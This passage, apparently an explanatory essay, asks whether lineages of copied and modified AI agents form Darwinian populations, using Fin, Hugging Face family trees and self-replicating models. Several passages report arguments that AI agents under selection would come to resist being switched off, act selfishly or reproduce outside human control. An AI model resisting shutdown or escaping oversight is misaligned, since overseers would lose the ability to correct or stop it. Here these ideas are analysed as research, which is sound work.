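# When populations of copied and fine-tuned AI agents become units of selection

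## How AI agents are copied, and what a unit of selection is

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, made up of a language model and its instructions, memory and tools. Companies and users copy agents, alter the copies, keep the ones that work and drop the rest. Organisms evolve by natural selection when they inherit differences that affect how many descendants they leave. Biologists have stated the conditions for this process broadly enough to cover nonliving things. Whether AI agents meet those conditions depends on how people copy them and what each copy inherits.

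The software company Intercom sells a customer-service agent called Fin, which answers questions from its clients' customers. Its engineers improve Fin by A/B testing, in which some customers get the current version, others get an altered one, and the company compares the results. According to the podcast The Experimentation Edge, the team tests every change this way, even one-character changes to the instructions, and considers a win rate of 20 to 30 percent healthy. A winning version goes out to everyone, and the next experiment starts from there. When a version loses, the engineers may look for the part that caused the problem, fix only that, and run the test again. In one experiment, giving Fin more of the conversation history made it more helpful but also more prone to making false promises. A small change to its instructions then removed the false promises and kept most of the gain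 in helpfulness.

### The layers of an agent

A version of Fin includes more than a language model. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes 15 to 20 subcomponents, each paired with a model suited to its job, such as verifying answers or checking them against company policy. Most agents are simpler, but they use the same few layers.

| Layer | What it is | How a copy gets it | How it changes |
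|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside a language model, often billions, that training adjusts | An exact copy of a file, or shared access to one file on a server | More training, merging, or a switch to another model |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights that suits a model to one job | An exact copy, usable only with the model it belongs to | Fine-tuning |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation | A copy of the text | Rewriting, by a person or a model |
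| Memory | Notes and records that the agent saves and later reloads | Only if someone, or the agent itself, carries the records over | Every task can add to it |
| Tools | Programs and services that the agent can call, such as a search engine or a refund system | The same code and permissions | Adding, editing or removing a tool |

The simplest way to copy an agent is deployment, in which a company starts another instance (a running copy) from the same files. Instances of one version have no differences that a later version would inherit, unless their memories diverge and someone keeps those memories. Fine-tuning produces a modified descendant by continuing to train an existing model on chosen examples. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, so the result has several parents. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) reports that merging text-to-image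 models, while adapting them only for Japanese prompts, produced a model that improved in Japanese and kept its strong English. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can make a model lose skills it had before. In distillation, developers train a new model on an older model's outputs, which passes on behaviour without passing on weights.

Rewriting a prompt takes far fewer resources than any of these and doesn't require a person. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during a single uninterrupted run. They propose that regulators ask whether any such system can "become a lineage". A lineage is a chain of variants, each derived from an earlier one by copying or modification. A variant is a version that differs from others in a way its copies can inherit.

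### Lewontin's conditions

The usual test for natural selection comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, whose *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour. Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates. Fitness is heritable, meaning parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do so too. While these principles hold, the population will change.

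The book chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reprints a plainer version that Lewontin wrote in 1985, in which the heredity principle requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. The two versions can give different answers for AI agents. A copied prompt is identical to its parent, so its traits are heritable, but its fitness may not be, because a prompt that won last month may do badly this month if customers are asking about something else.

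Neither version refers to genes. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, and remarked that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents for cultural reasons. The competitors also don't have to compete for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. The simplest case Lewontin described involves RNA molecules rather than organisms. Sol Spiegelman's group put the molecules in a test tube with the raw materials and the enzyme that copies them, and occasional copying mistakes produced mutants. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute. RNA has no aims, and the mutant had an advantage only in the environment the experimenters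 had created by adding the chemical.

Selection can occur with or without intention. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variation comes from or why some variants leave more copies. Breeding dogs for gentleness satisfies the conditions. So does Intercom's development of Fin, because versions differ, a new version keeps most of the old one, and Intercom gives the version that pleases customers to more of them. Biologists would call the set of versions a Darwinian population, at least in a minimal sense, since it has variation, inheritance, and differences in reproduction that depend on the variation.

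In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, defines retention very loosely. It includes customising an earlier agent, one agent imitating another, and even training from scratch, provided the developers reuse an architecture or dataset that worked before. The mathematics of selection permits this, since it requires similarity between successive versions, not literal reproduction. But by that standard web browsers also evolve, as Hendrycks says, and so does most technology. The looser the inheritance, the less anyone can infer about whether a particular trait will persist and build up. Predicting this depends on heritability, which is how far differences between parent variants reappear among their copies.

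### Replicators and interactors

Swift deer escape predators, leave more fawns than slow deer do, and pass on their swiftness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) uses this example to distinguish two roles. The deer is what the philosopher David Hull called an interactor, because it lives or dies as a whole when it meets a predator. Its genes are replicators, because they pass on their structure directly when they are copied into offspring. Hull took the term "replicator" from Richard Dawkins and narrowed its meaning.

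For an AI agent, the interactor is the running system that answers a customer. The replicators are the files and texts from which the company builds the next system. A customer reacts to a reply and never sees the prompt, adapter or model behind it. Useless material can therefore spread, because a sentence that has no effect is copied along with the successful prompt that contains it. Testing one trait at a time is partly a defence against this, since the two versions then differ in only one respect.

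The size of a replicator depends on what people copy together. Geneticists likewise cannot treat genes as separate replicators when they are nearly always inherited together. If a firm always ships a prompt, an adapter and a set of tools as one package, the package is the replicator. Once developers start copying good prompts from one agent into another, each prompt has its own lineage and can outlast any of the models that ran it.

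Dawkins also distinguished DNA in a hen's egg, which can have an endless line of descendants, from DNA in her wing, which is a dead end. The notes an agent makes during a conversation are likewise a dead end if the company deletes them afterwards, but they can have descendants if it saves them to a memory that later versions load. A change in the company's storage policy can therefore turn a passing quirk into something that selection can act on, with no change to the model.

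Biologists and philosophers disagree about which role the term "unit of selection" should refer to. Dawkins applied it to replicators. *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection* (Gould and Lloyd, 1999) argues that interactors are the causal unit, and that they exist at several levels, from genes upwards. The most useful definition for AI agents draws on both roles. A unit of selection is an entity that varies, passes its traits to copies, and leaves more or fewer copies because of those traits. Its fitness is the expected number of viable copies it leaves, whoever makes them. An agent variant qualifies if people copy it more or less whole. As with deer, the lineage evolves rather than any single instance.

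### Training, sorting and cumulative evolution

Ordinary training differs from evolution, though people often say that a model "evolved" during training. An algorithm repeatedly measures one model's errors and adjusts its weights to reduce them, so the model changes as an animal does when it learns. This process doesn't require a population of competing models or any copying.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry relies on a similar point from the researcher Eric Drexler, that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". That is a fair account of how a laboratory trains a model, but not of how Intercom selects versions of Fin. Intercom compares whole running agents in front of real customers and uses the results to decide which version to copy. When the team deliberately slowed Fin's replies, positive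 feedback rose, likely because a short wait makes an AI seem to be doing real work. On that measure, the slower version beats an otherwise identical one, though the team didn't have to train any weights to make it slower.

Choosing among existing variants is sorting, and by itself it soon runs out. Suppose a firm writes ten prompts, tests them and keeps the best. Its agent improves once, up to the level of the best prompt in the batch. Lewontin gives a formula for the analogous case of two kinds of pollen that compete to fertilise the same plants:

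p_t = p_0 / m^t

Here p_0 is the starting frequency of the inferior gene, p_t is its frequency after t generations, and m is the advantage of the better pollen. In the evening primrose *Oenothera*, m is 2.7 for one pair of genes, and the inferior gene becomes ten times rarer in about 2.3 generations. Strong selection quickly uses up the differences it acts on, and then has no further effect until a new variant appears.

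Cumulative evolution needs a supply of new variants over many rounds, with each round starting from the survivors of earlier ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system for improving coding agents, works this way. It keeps an archive of agents, picks one as a parent, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on programming tasks. Boudry explains in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the tests are SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges, and that success on them largely determines which agents produce offspring. Because the agents' skill is in writing code, a better parent may also be better at producing the next modification. However, people chose both tests, and an agent that fails them has no other way to leave descendants.

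Fin's improvement also looks cumulative, though its record is harder to interpret. In a post on its Fin blog, Intercom says Fin has improved by about 1 percent every month across more than 6,000 customers, and credits hundreds of A/B tests for the quality of the system that retrieves information for Fin's answers. Some of the gain must also have come from switching to newer models developed by another company. According to OpenAI, Intercom ran live tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, comparing customer satisfaction and the rate at which Fin resolved queries, and moved to the newer model within days. The monthly figure does not separate the effect of such switches from that of the small changes carried over from one version of Fin to the next.

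Engineers also make changes for a purpose, as in the repair of the false promises. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, notes that evolving AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. This can make cumulative change much faster. It also makes the process less like the standard biological case, at least by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's criteria, under which populations can be more or less Darwinian.

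### Breeders, ecosystems and an old idea

In Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's breeder scenario, people decide which AI systems to copy and by what criteria. In their ecosystem scenario, copying and survival depend on an open environment that no one controls.

The idea that machines might evolve is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper on 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler traced the descent of machines from the lever and the wedge. He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. In 2023, Hendrycks used Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to argue that competition would favour selfish AI agents. Boudry and Friederich replied in 2025 that AI was being domesticated, with people controlling its reproduction, and that the danger was that it would go feral, reproducing outside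 human control. The dispute continued in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Reply to Boudry*, disagreed with Boudry about how near that danger is.

Both sides accept that breeding by humans can satisfy Lewontin's minimal conditions. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) shows that a small language model can copy itself and be a Darwinian replicator, and that how it replicates determines what can evolve. Fin has variants, descendants and winners, but the company decides which of them to copy. Which conditions for Darwinian evolution do the agents now in use meet, and what would follow if they came to meet the rest?

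## Testing whether a population of AI agents is Darwinian

Lewontin's principles give a yes-or-no test, which things as different as RNA in a test tube, web browsers and versions of Fin all pass. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) proposed a graded test instead. A review of the book (O'Connor, 2012, *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*) traces the proposal to a fault in short summaries like Lewontin's. These summaries are meant to cover every genuine case of natural selection and also to describe a mechanism that anyone can follow, but a summary that does one well tends to do the other badly.

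Godfrey-Smith therefore places each population in a space with several axes, which represent properties that affect how the population changes. Paradigm cases score high and can evolve useful new structures, such as eyes. Minimal cases meet Lewontin's conditions but may never produce anything so complex. Marginal cases have only some of the features of a Darwinian population. A company with a minimal population of agents can expect the best existing versions to spread. In a paradigm population, small inherited changes could add up to an ability or a fault that no one designed.

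### Five properties of a population

Fidelity of inheritance is how closely copies resemble their parents. When fidelity is too low, copying mistakes destroy useful traits faster than selection can accumulate them, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Perfect fidelity also stops evolution, unless new variants come from somewhere else. Boudry and Friederich give cells and computer viruses as contrasting examples. Cells with a nucleus generally make no more than about one error per ten billion base pairs of DNA in each generation, which still leaves some variation for selection to act on. Most computer viruses spread without any source of variation, and so hardly evolve. Copies of an agent's files are normally exact too, so new variants arise mainly because a person or a model changes something on purpose.

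Abundance of variation depends on both how many variants there are and how much they differ. Ten prompts that differ only in their greetings provide much less variation for selection to act on than ten prompts that call on different tools.

A fitness landscape is a map on which every possible variant has a place, similar variants are neighbours, and height stands for fitness. On a smooth landscape, a small change in a trait makes a small difference to fitness, so a lineage can climb by many small improvements. On a rugged one, a small change can ruin a good variant. Populations then get stuck on poor arrangements because no series of small improvements leads to a better one, as Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) describe in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews with the same title as the book. Intercom tests even one-character changes to Fin's instructions,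 which makes sense if the landscape for prompts is partly rugged.

Godfrey-Smith also asks how far reproductive success depends on intrinsic traits, such as the length of an animal's limbs, rather than on external events, such as a lightning strike. An agent may spread because it resolves more complaints, or because its maker bundles it with popular office software. If success depends mostly on external factors like bundling, the traits of the agents that spread are more or less random, and the population drifts.

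The last property is competition, or how much one member's reproduction reduces that of the others. Selection doesn't strictly require it, as Lewontin's example of bacteria with more broth than they can use shows. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* still includes it, and *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that competition over reproduction is a core attribute of the paradigm cases. AI agents compete in some respects, since two agents can't both have the same customer-service contract, but one developer downloading a model doesn't prevent others from downloading it too.

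These properties are all hard to measure. Godfrey-Smith responded by scoring them only as high, intermediate or low, and called the space "a heuristic device". O'Connor doubts that coarse scores solve the problem. Suppose one population has a moderately smooth landscape throughout, while another's is half flat and half rugged. They could have the same average score and still evolve quite differently. A customer-service prompt might well have the second kind of landscape, since many changes to its greeting would make no difference and a small change to its refund rule could be disastrous.

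### What counts as reproduction

AI agents can arguably reproduce even though people and computers make the copies, since viruses don't make their own copies either. In a later textbook chapter, *Individuals*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) calls viruses and genes scaffolded reproducers because they depend on external machinery to copy them. He distinguishes them from simple reproducers, such as cells, which have the machinery inside them, and collective reproducers, such as animals, which consist of smaller things that can reproduce.

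Retroviruses, which include HIV, are a useful comparison. The infected cell makes both the genetic material and the protein coat of each new virus, so the parent virus passes on its structure but no matter. Retroviruses still evolve, often to the detriment of their hosts. In the reviews by Dennett and colleagues, the philosopher Daniel Dennett extends the point with an imaginary couple. A computer reads both their genomes and mixes them as sexual reproduction would, and a laboratory then builds the resulting DNA and places it in an egg. Godfrey-Smith agreed that the child would be the couple's offspring. On this view, an agent also has offspring when a server copies its files.

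Identical copies also count as separate individuals. Some botanists treat all the genetically identical plants that grow from one seed as a single scattered organism. Godfrey-Smith rejects this as a general rule because it would mean that a bacterium that divides without mutating has not reproduced, even though bacteria clearly evolve. A thousand identical instances of one agent are a thousand individuals, though selection cannot act among them because they do not differ.

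Updating all of a company's running agents overnight is like metamorphosis. Godfrey-Smith points out that in metamorphosis one "parent" can have only one "offspring", so individuals are replaced but don't multiply. Without multiplication, members of a population can differ in fitness only if the population keeps shrinking. Intercom's A/B tests are closer to reproduction, since two versions run side by side and the winner then takes over the loser's customers.

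Prions are a doubtful case of reproduction. They are misfolded proteins that cause existing proteins to misfold in the same way. Godfrey-Smith is reluctant to call this reproduction because the prion reshapes a protein without making a new one. Pasting a prompt into an existing agent similarly changes the agent without creating another, but it does make another copy of the prompt.

Three further criteria apply to collective reproducers. The first is a bottleneck, a stage at which the life cycle narrows. A human starts as one cell, so a mutation in that cell can affect the entire body. The second is a germ line, a set of parts specialised for reproduction, such as the cells that produce eggs and sperm. The third is integration, how far the parts depend on one another and divide up the work. Humans score high on all three. Oaks have much less separation between reproductive and other cells,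 and a herd of buffalo scores low on all three criteria.

Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2013) think these criteria are too restrictive. Biofilms, which are communities of bacteria, have repeatable life cycles and interact with their environment as a whole, but have no bottleneck. The criteria matter most for groups of agents, because a single agent's prompt and weights can't copy themselves. But if a company builds every instance of an agent from one short prompt, that prompt still acts as a bottleneck, and changing a sentence in it changes every instance. If the company also deletes what instances learn on the job, it has in effect separated a germ line from the rest of the agent.

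### The Price equation

Whether a trait spreads depends on how many copies its bearers leave and on how well those copies keep it. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, separates the two effects:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the value of some trait in one parent, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average value from one generation to the next. w is the number of copies the parent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w over all parents. Δz is the average difference in the trait between a parent's copies and the parent. Cov is covariance, which is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and E is the average over all parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* calls the covariance term "selection" and the other term "transmission bias".

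In a hypothetical population, half the agents have a trait, such as asking for confirmation before issuing a refund. These agents have z = 1 and leave an average of 1.2 copies each, because customers trust them. The rest have z = 0 and leave an average of 0.8. The average of w, the number of copies, is therefore 1. The covariance of w and z is the average of w times z (0.6) minus the product of their averages (0.5), or 0.1. If every copy is faithful, the trait's share of the population rises by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6.

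Now suppose that 10 percent of the copies made from agents with the trait lose it, perhaps because developers shorten the prompt. For these agents, Δz is −0.1. They are half the population and leave 1.2 copies each, so the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1), or −0.06. If the developers instead rebuilt every copy from a common base that lacks the trait, Δz would be −1.

| What happens in copying | Selection term | Transmission term | New share with the trait |
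|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy keeps the trait | +0.10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 10% of the copies lose it | +0.10 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| Every copy comes from a base without it | +0.10 | −0.60 | 0 |

Selection is equally strong in all three cases, but inheritance differs, and in the last case customers' preference for the trait has no effect on the next generation. In this population, selection and loss cancel out when one copy in six loses the trait. If the loss stays at 10 percent and the two kinds of agent keep leaving copies at the same relative rates, the trait levels off at 70 percent of the population.

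The equation is an accounting identity that divides up a change that has already happened. Forecasting the next generation requires assuming that the copying rates and losses will stay the same. The equation's two terms also depend on the current make-up of the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the covariance is largest when competing types are about equally common. If 95 percent of the agents already asked for confirmation, faithful copying at the same rates would raise that share by less than two percentage points.

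The equation is mainly useful for preventing people from mistaking other causes of a trend for selection. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five singers in the previous generation. In the first version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled in something more predictable. In the third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot so much that their own songs still came out simpler. The average song became simpler in all three versions, and the graphs look almost identical, but selection caused the trend in the first, played no part in the second, and worked against it in the third. Someone who sees agents becoming more agreeable from one version to the next therefore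 can't conclude that users are selecting agreeable agents. Developers may be making each new version a little more agreeable than its parent, whichever parent they start from.

It is also not enough that successful parents have a trait and that copies usually resemble their parents. The philosopher Samir Okasha, whose argument the encyclopedia reports, points out that the parents with many copies may not be the ones whose copies resemble them. Some agents with the trait might have many descendants, all heavily altered by developers, while others with the trait have very few but faithful copies. Both of Lewontin's correlations can then hold without the population evolving. For the population to respond to selection, parents that leave many copies must leave copies that have the trait.

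### Which part of an agent is the unit

To apply the equation, researchers have to decide what to count. Godfrey-Smith applies the same test for a unit of selection to genes, organisms, groups, artifacts and ideas, and more than one kind of thing can pass. Researchers then have to find out empirically which of these take part in significant evolution and which in trivial evolution.

In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) argues that the units of selection are whole trained models and their lineages. On this view, training is development, like the growth of one organism, and evolution happens afterwards, when people copy, modify, deploy, distil or abandon the finished models. Dalla Riva gives four conditions under which this process makes models a Darwinian population. Three apply Lewontin's principles to models,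 which inherit features such as weights, architecture or training data and become parents more often if they do better in deployment. The fourth is that success depends on the whole model's performance across its tasks.

The condition about whole-model performance makes the model the unit of selection, because a layer can't succeed or fail separately if buyers judge the complete model. But the argument holds only if AI companies choose parent models this way, which it doesn't establish. To derive how a population of models would change, Dalla Riva also has to assume that a model's fitness doesn't depend on how common its rivals are, and that the tasks stay much the same over the period. The assumption about rivals is a poor fit for a market in which each release makes older models less attractive. In Dalla Riva's experiment with populations of very small language models, selection lowered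 the average error persistently but only weakly.

A model is also only one part of an agent. When Intercom moved Fin to a newer OpenAI model, it could replace the weights and keep the instructions and tools. An agent may have weights from one company, a prompt from another agent and a tool from somewhere else. Parts of a plant can have separate histories too. Godfrey-Smith describes Pinot meunier, a champagne grape that carries a mutation in only one of its three cell layers and that growers have propagated by cuttings for centuries. A cell in the mutant layer of a French vine is more closely related to the same layer of a vine in New Zealand than to an adjacent cell in another layer. But each cutting includes all three layers, so the vine still passes on its mixture as a whole, as an agent does if people copy the whole package.

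Adapters are weaker candidates. Developers make many of them, but each goes out of use along with its base model. Adapters also seldom have descendants. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) left them out of part of the analysis in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* because adapters are far less likely than full fine-tunes to have offspring.

Prompts are better candidates for units of selection. They pass readily between agents, can survive a change of model, and are easy to revise. They also have short generations, which matters because a variant that reproduces twice as fast as its rival will spread even if both leave the same number of offspring per generation (an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Godfrey-Smith). A developer can put a prompt through dozens of rounds of testing between model releases. If selection changes an agent's behaviour during that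 time, it is probably acting on prompts.

Similar prompts don't always have a common ancestor, though. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, argue that people can maintain a culture by convergent transformation, in which they separately change what they learn in the same direction. Developers who have never seen one another's work might all tell their agents not to invent refund policies because all their agents had invented them. For this reason, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, distinguish between change, selection and replication. A population of cultural items can change over time without selection, and selection can act on it without faithful copying. To show that prompts are replicators, a researcher would need evidence of who copied from whom.

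In most current agents, memories are the weakest candidates. They vary a lot because each instance has different conversations, but few reach another instance unless someone saves them for later versions.

The unit of selection depends on what people judge together as well as what they copy together. If a firm swaps prompts freely among agents and tests each prompt separately, each prompt is a unit of selection, and the agent is a temporary combination of parts.

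### Family trees on Hugging Face

The largest body of evidence about inheritance concerns models rather than complete agents. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, a model's page often records which earlier model it came from. Laufer and colleagues collected data on 1.86 million of these models and drew their family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 is fairly small, with 147 models over five generations. The original model has eighteen direct descendants. Five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantizations, which are copies that store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own. Some other lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

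The researchers used each model's metadata in place of DNA. This is text listing details such as the model's licence, task and languages. They measured how many terms two models had in common, giving more weight to rare terms. Fine-tuned models from the same family were much more alike than models paired at random. But siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite, because siblings would differ from each other by two sets of changes and from their parent by only one. Siblings on Hugging Face instead tend to change in the same direction.

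Parent and child models had different licences in 15 percent of about 320,000 parent-child links, and different tasks in 23 percent. Most of the licence changes (84 percent) fit a single ordering that runs broadly from restrictive company licences to more permissive ones. Some of these changes seem to breach the original model's terms. Fine-tuned models also list fewer languages than their parents, and increasingly only English. Their documentation is about half as long as their parents', and about 30 percent of derived models have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

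Laufer and colleagues suggest that models are evolving in response to pressures from their environment, such as a large market for English-language products. But their study averaged changes over links from parent to child, which counts each parent once for every child it has. The transmission term in the Price equation weights parents the same way, so the study measured how models change when developers copy them. To measure selection, it would also have to show that models with permissive licences, for example, have more children than comparable models without them. A steady trend can occur without such a difference, as in Nettle's simulations. The researchers think the standard phrases in the documentation come from software packages that write it automatically, and such a package would have the same effect on the children of popular and unpopular models.

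Metadata is also an imperfect guide to what a model has inherited. A model listed as English-only may still handle French well, because fine-tuning left most of its weights nearly unchanged. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that over 60 percent of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their ancestry, and proposed reconstructing family trees from the weights. Doing this at scale would give a better estimate of fidelity than licences and language tags do.

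### Five populations compared

The table applies Godfrey-Smith's five properties to populations of AI systems. Open-weight models are models anyone can download and alter. Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The archive is a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which breeds coding agents. Self-funding agents would earn money to pay for their own computing. The scores are judgements, and only the row on fine-tunes is supported by a large dataset.

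| Population | Fidelity | Variation | Smoothness | Success depends on intrinsic traits | Competition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances of one hosted model | High | Very low | Hardly relevant | Low | Low | Marginal |
| Open-weight fine-tunes | Intermediate to high | High | Intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate | Minimal |
| Copied prompts and skills | High if word for word | High | Low to intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate | Minimal |
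| Archive of self-modifying research agents | High | Intermediate | Intermediate | High | High | Closest to paradigm |
| Self-funding agents | Probably high | Unknown | Unknown | Intermediate to high | High | Could become paradigm |

Instances of a hosted model are the most numerous and the least Darwinian. The company starts more of them when demand rises and shuts some down when it falls, regardless of how individual instances behave. They are much like the cells of a human body, which vary slightly and reproduce. A skin cell has no long-term descendants however well it does, because it isn't in the germ line. Godfrey-Smith calls such cells partly "de-Darwinized" because the evolution of the larger organism has taken away most of their capacity to evolve separately. A hosting company has a similar effect on instances by starting them all from the same files and saving nothing afterwards.

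Fine-tunes and prompts vary widely, but their success depends on many things besides their own qualities. A model from a famous lab will attract more developers than an equally good one from an unknown developer, and a prompt may spread because a well-known programmer posted it. A prompt's success also depends on the model that runs it. A skill written for one model may do badly on the next, which makes its fitness landscape more rugged and less stable.

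The archive scores high because its designers built it to accumulate improvements. The tests make success depend on an agent's own code, and each parent chosen for a round of modification takes a place another could have had. People also keep the archive under tight control, since they wrote the tests and can switch it off. So a population can be close to the paradigm on all five properties and still be entirely within the breeder scenario.

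Self-funding agents would compete for customers and computing power, and those that earned more could pay for more copies. But if they all ran the same files, the population would grow without evolving. The definition alone doesn't determine their scores, which would depend largely on whether the agents, or the people using them, changed the copies in ways that later copies kept.

### Foresight and mixing

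Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's framework to argue that AI evolution is far from a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution. Engineers understand their systems to some degree, so they propose changes they expect to work, and sometimes replace a whole design at once that biological evolution would have to change step by step. People also choose which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider this choice more important than the source of the changes, because a breeder who keeps only docile animals will produce docile animals even if the variation is random.

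They also argue that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages mix. In the paradigm cases, traits pass from parents to offspring and lineages form a branching tree. AI developers tangle the branches by borrowing from competitors and from older systems that aren't direct ancestors of their own. So the fact that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions doesn't establish Hendrycks's conclusion that selection will make AI selfish.

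Judged by the five properties, the archive counts against the claim that foresight makes evolution less Darwinian. A language model proposes its variants and human tests choose among them, yet it has the best scores in the table. Foresight can even raise the scores. A good engineer finds workable variants on a rugged landscape where nearly all random changes would fail, and a well-run A/B test makes success depend more on intrinsic traits and less on luck. Boudry and Friederich reach their verdict by adding another dimension, the degree to which intelligent agents direct the process, which they regard as the most important one. That is reasonable for their purpose. The five properties indicate how well a population can accumulate adaptations, but not whether those adaptations will be good for people, which depends heavily on who is choosing and what they want.

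Foresight also varies from row to row. The designers of an archive decide the criteria for the whole population. On Hugging Face, each developer plans one model, and no one plans the whole population. The first developers' licences restrict what others may do, yet the licences of later models have loosened. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can produce results no participant intended, but deny that this makes selection blind. They also accept that engineers understand deep learning systems poorly, and compare the engineers to plant breeders before modern genetics, who sometimes found that a new variety of potato was poisonous. Those breeders fully controlled which plants reproduced, but when they selected for traits they could see, they also got other traits.

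The evidence on mixing is divided. Merges, which give a model several parents, are much rarer on Hugging Face than other kinds of descent, so the recorded lineages of weights mostly branch like trees. But the records leave out borrowed ideas, and Dalla Riva lists several that have spread between laboratories, including methods of training with human feedback. Either way, mixing doesn't prevent evolution. Bacteria often take up genes from unrelated bacteria, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, yet they are among the clearest examples of natural selection.

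Mixing changes the unit of selection. Suppose developers rebuild their agents every month from the best available prompts, skills and models. Each new agent then has little in common with any one predecessor, so the transmission term in the Price equation is large and unpredictable for whole agents, but it is close to zero for a skill that is copied word for word. Selection among whole agents becomes less effective, while selection among skills may become more effective because each skill is combined with many different components and its success depends less on any one of them.

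The argument from human foresight would not apply to self-funding agents. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems competed for survival and resources over many generations, some would probably come to resist being switched off. But they doubt that AI would evolve blindly even outside human control, since intelligent agents could plan their own successors. Such planning would not make evolution any safer for people, because the agents would choose which traits to select for and people would have no say.

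## Copying errors, fine-tuning and inheritance: when a lineage can adapt

A change matters to evolution only if later copies keep it, whether a person or an agent plans it. Exact copying lets a good variant take over a market without losing its advantage, but the lineage then stops improving until a new variant appears. Copying errors can supply new variants, but only if the error rate stays below a certain limit.

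### The error threshold

Suppose a variant leaves 1.5 copies for every copy that a rival leaves, and that a fraction Q of its copies keep whatever makes it better. The other copies fall back to the rivals' level. For each copy a rival leaves, the variant then leaves 1.5 × Q copies that still have the advantage. While it is rare, its share of the population grows only if

1.5 × Q > 1

so Q has to exceed 1/1.5, or about 67 percent. If a variant copies s times as fast as its rivals, the condition is Q > 1/s. Biologists call this limit the error threshold. The simple version assumes that the rivals copy themselves accurately and that no copy regains an advantage its parent lost.

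The refund agents that asked for confirmation had the same 1.5-fold advantage, and their trait levelled off at 70 percent of the population when 10 percent of copies lost it. It would level off at 40 percent if 20 percent of copies lost it, and at 10 percent if 30 percent did. If a third of copies lost it, the trait would disappear, even though customers would prefer it as strongly as before.

The threshold is harder to meet when an advantage has many parts. If the advantage depends on 100 instructions, and each can be lost independently, then each must survive copying about 99.6 percent of the time. Copying files easily meets this standard, but a model that rewrites a long prompt from a summary may lose instructions too often to meet it.

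### Small models that reproduce

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Arend Hintze of Dalarna University in Sweden tested several ways for a language model to reproduce. The methods differ in what the offspring inherits and where new variants come from.

| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Source of new variants | Cost of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The exact weights | None | Copying a file |
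| Retraining from a genome | A short program | Errors in writing out the program | Training a small model |
| Copying and mutating weights | Slightly altered weights | Random changes to the weights | Copying a file |
| Teaching | A program and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the program | Days on one graphics card |
| Copying and fine-tuning | Weights and a set of training examples | Changes to the examples | One round of fine-tuning |

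A language model can't normally read its own weights. Hintze therefore used the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself, both to follow as instructions for building its offspring and to copy into them. In these experiments the description is a short computer program called the genome, which the model writes out when prompted with "Let there be life!" A sandbox runs the program, which builds a new network and trains it to write the same genome in response to the same prompt. The sandbox then prompts the new model, and the cycle repeats. Mutations arise because the sandbox chooses each character at random according to the model's probabilities, so a model that has memorised the genome imperfectly makes mistakes when writing it out.

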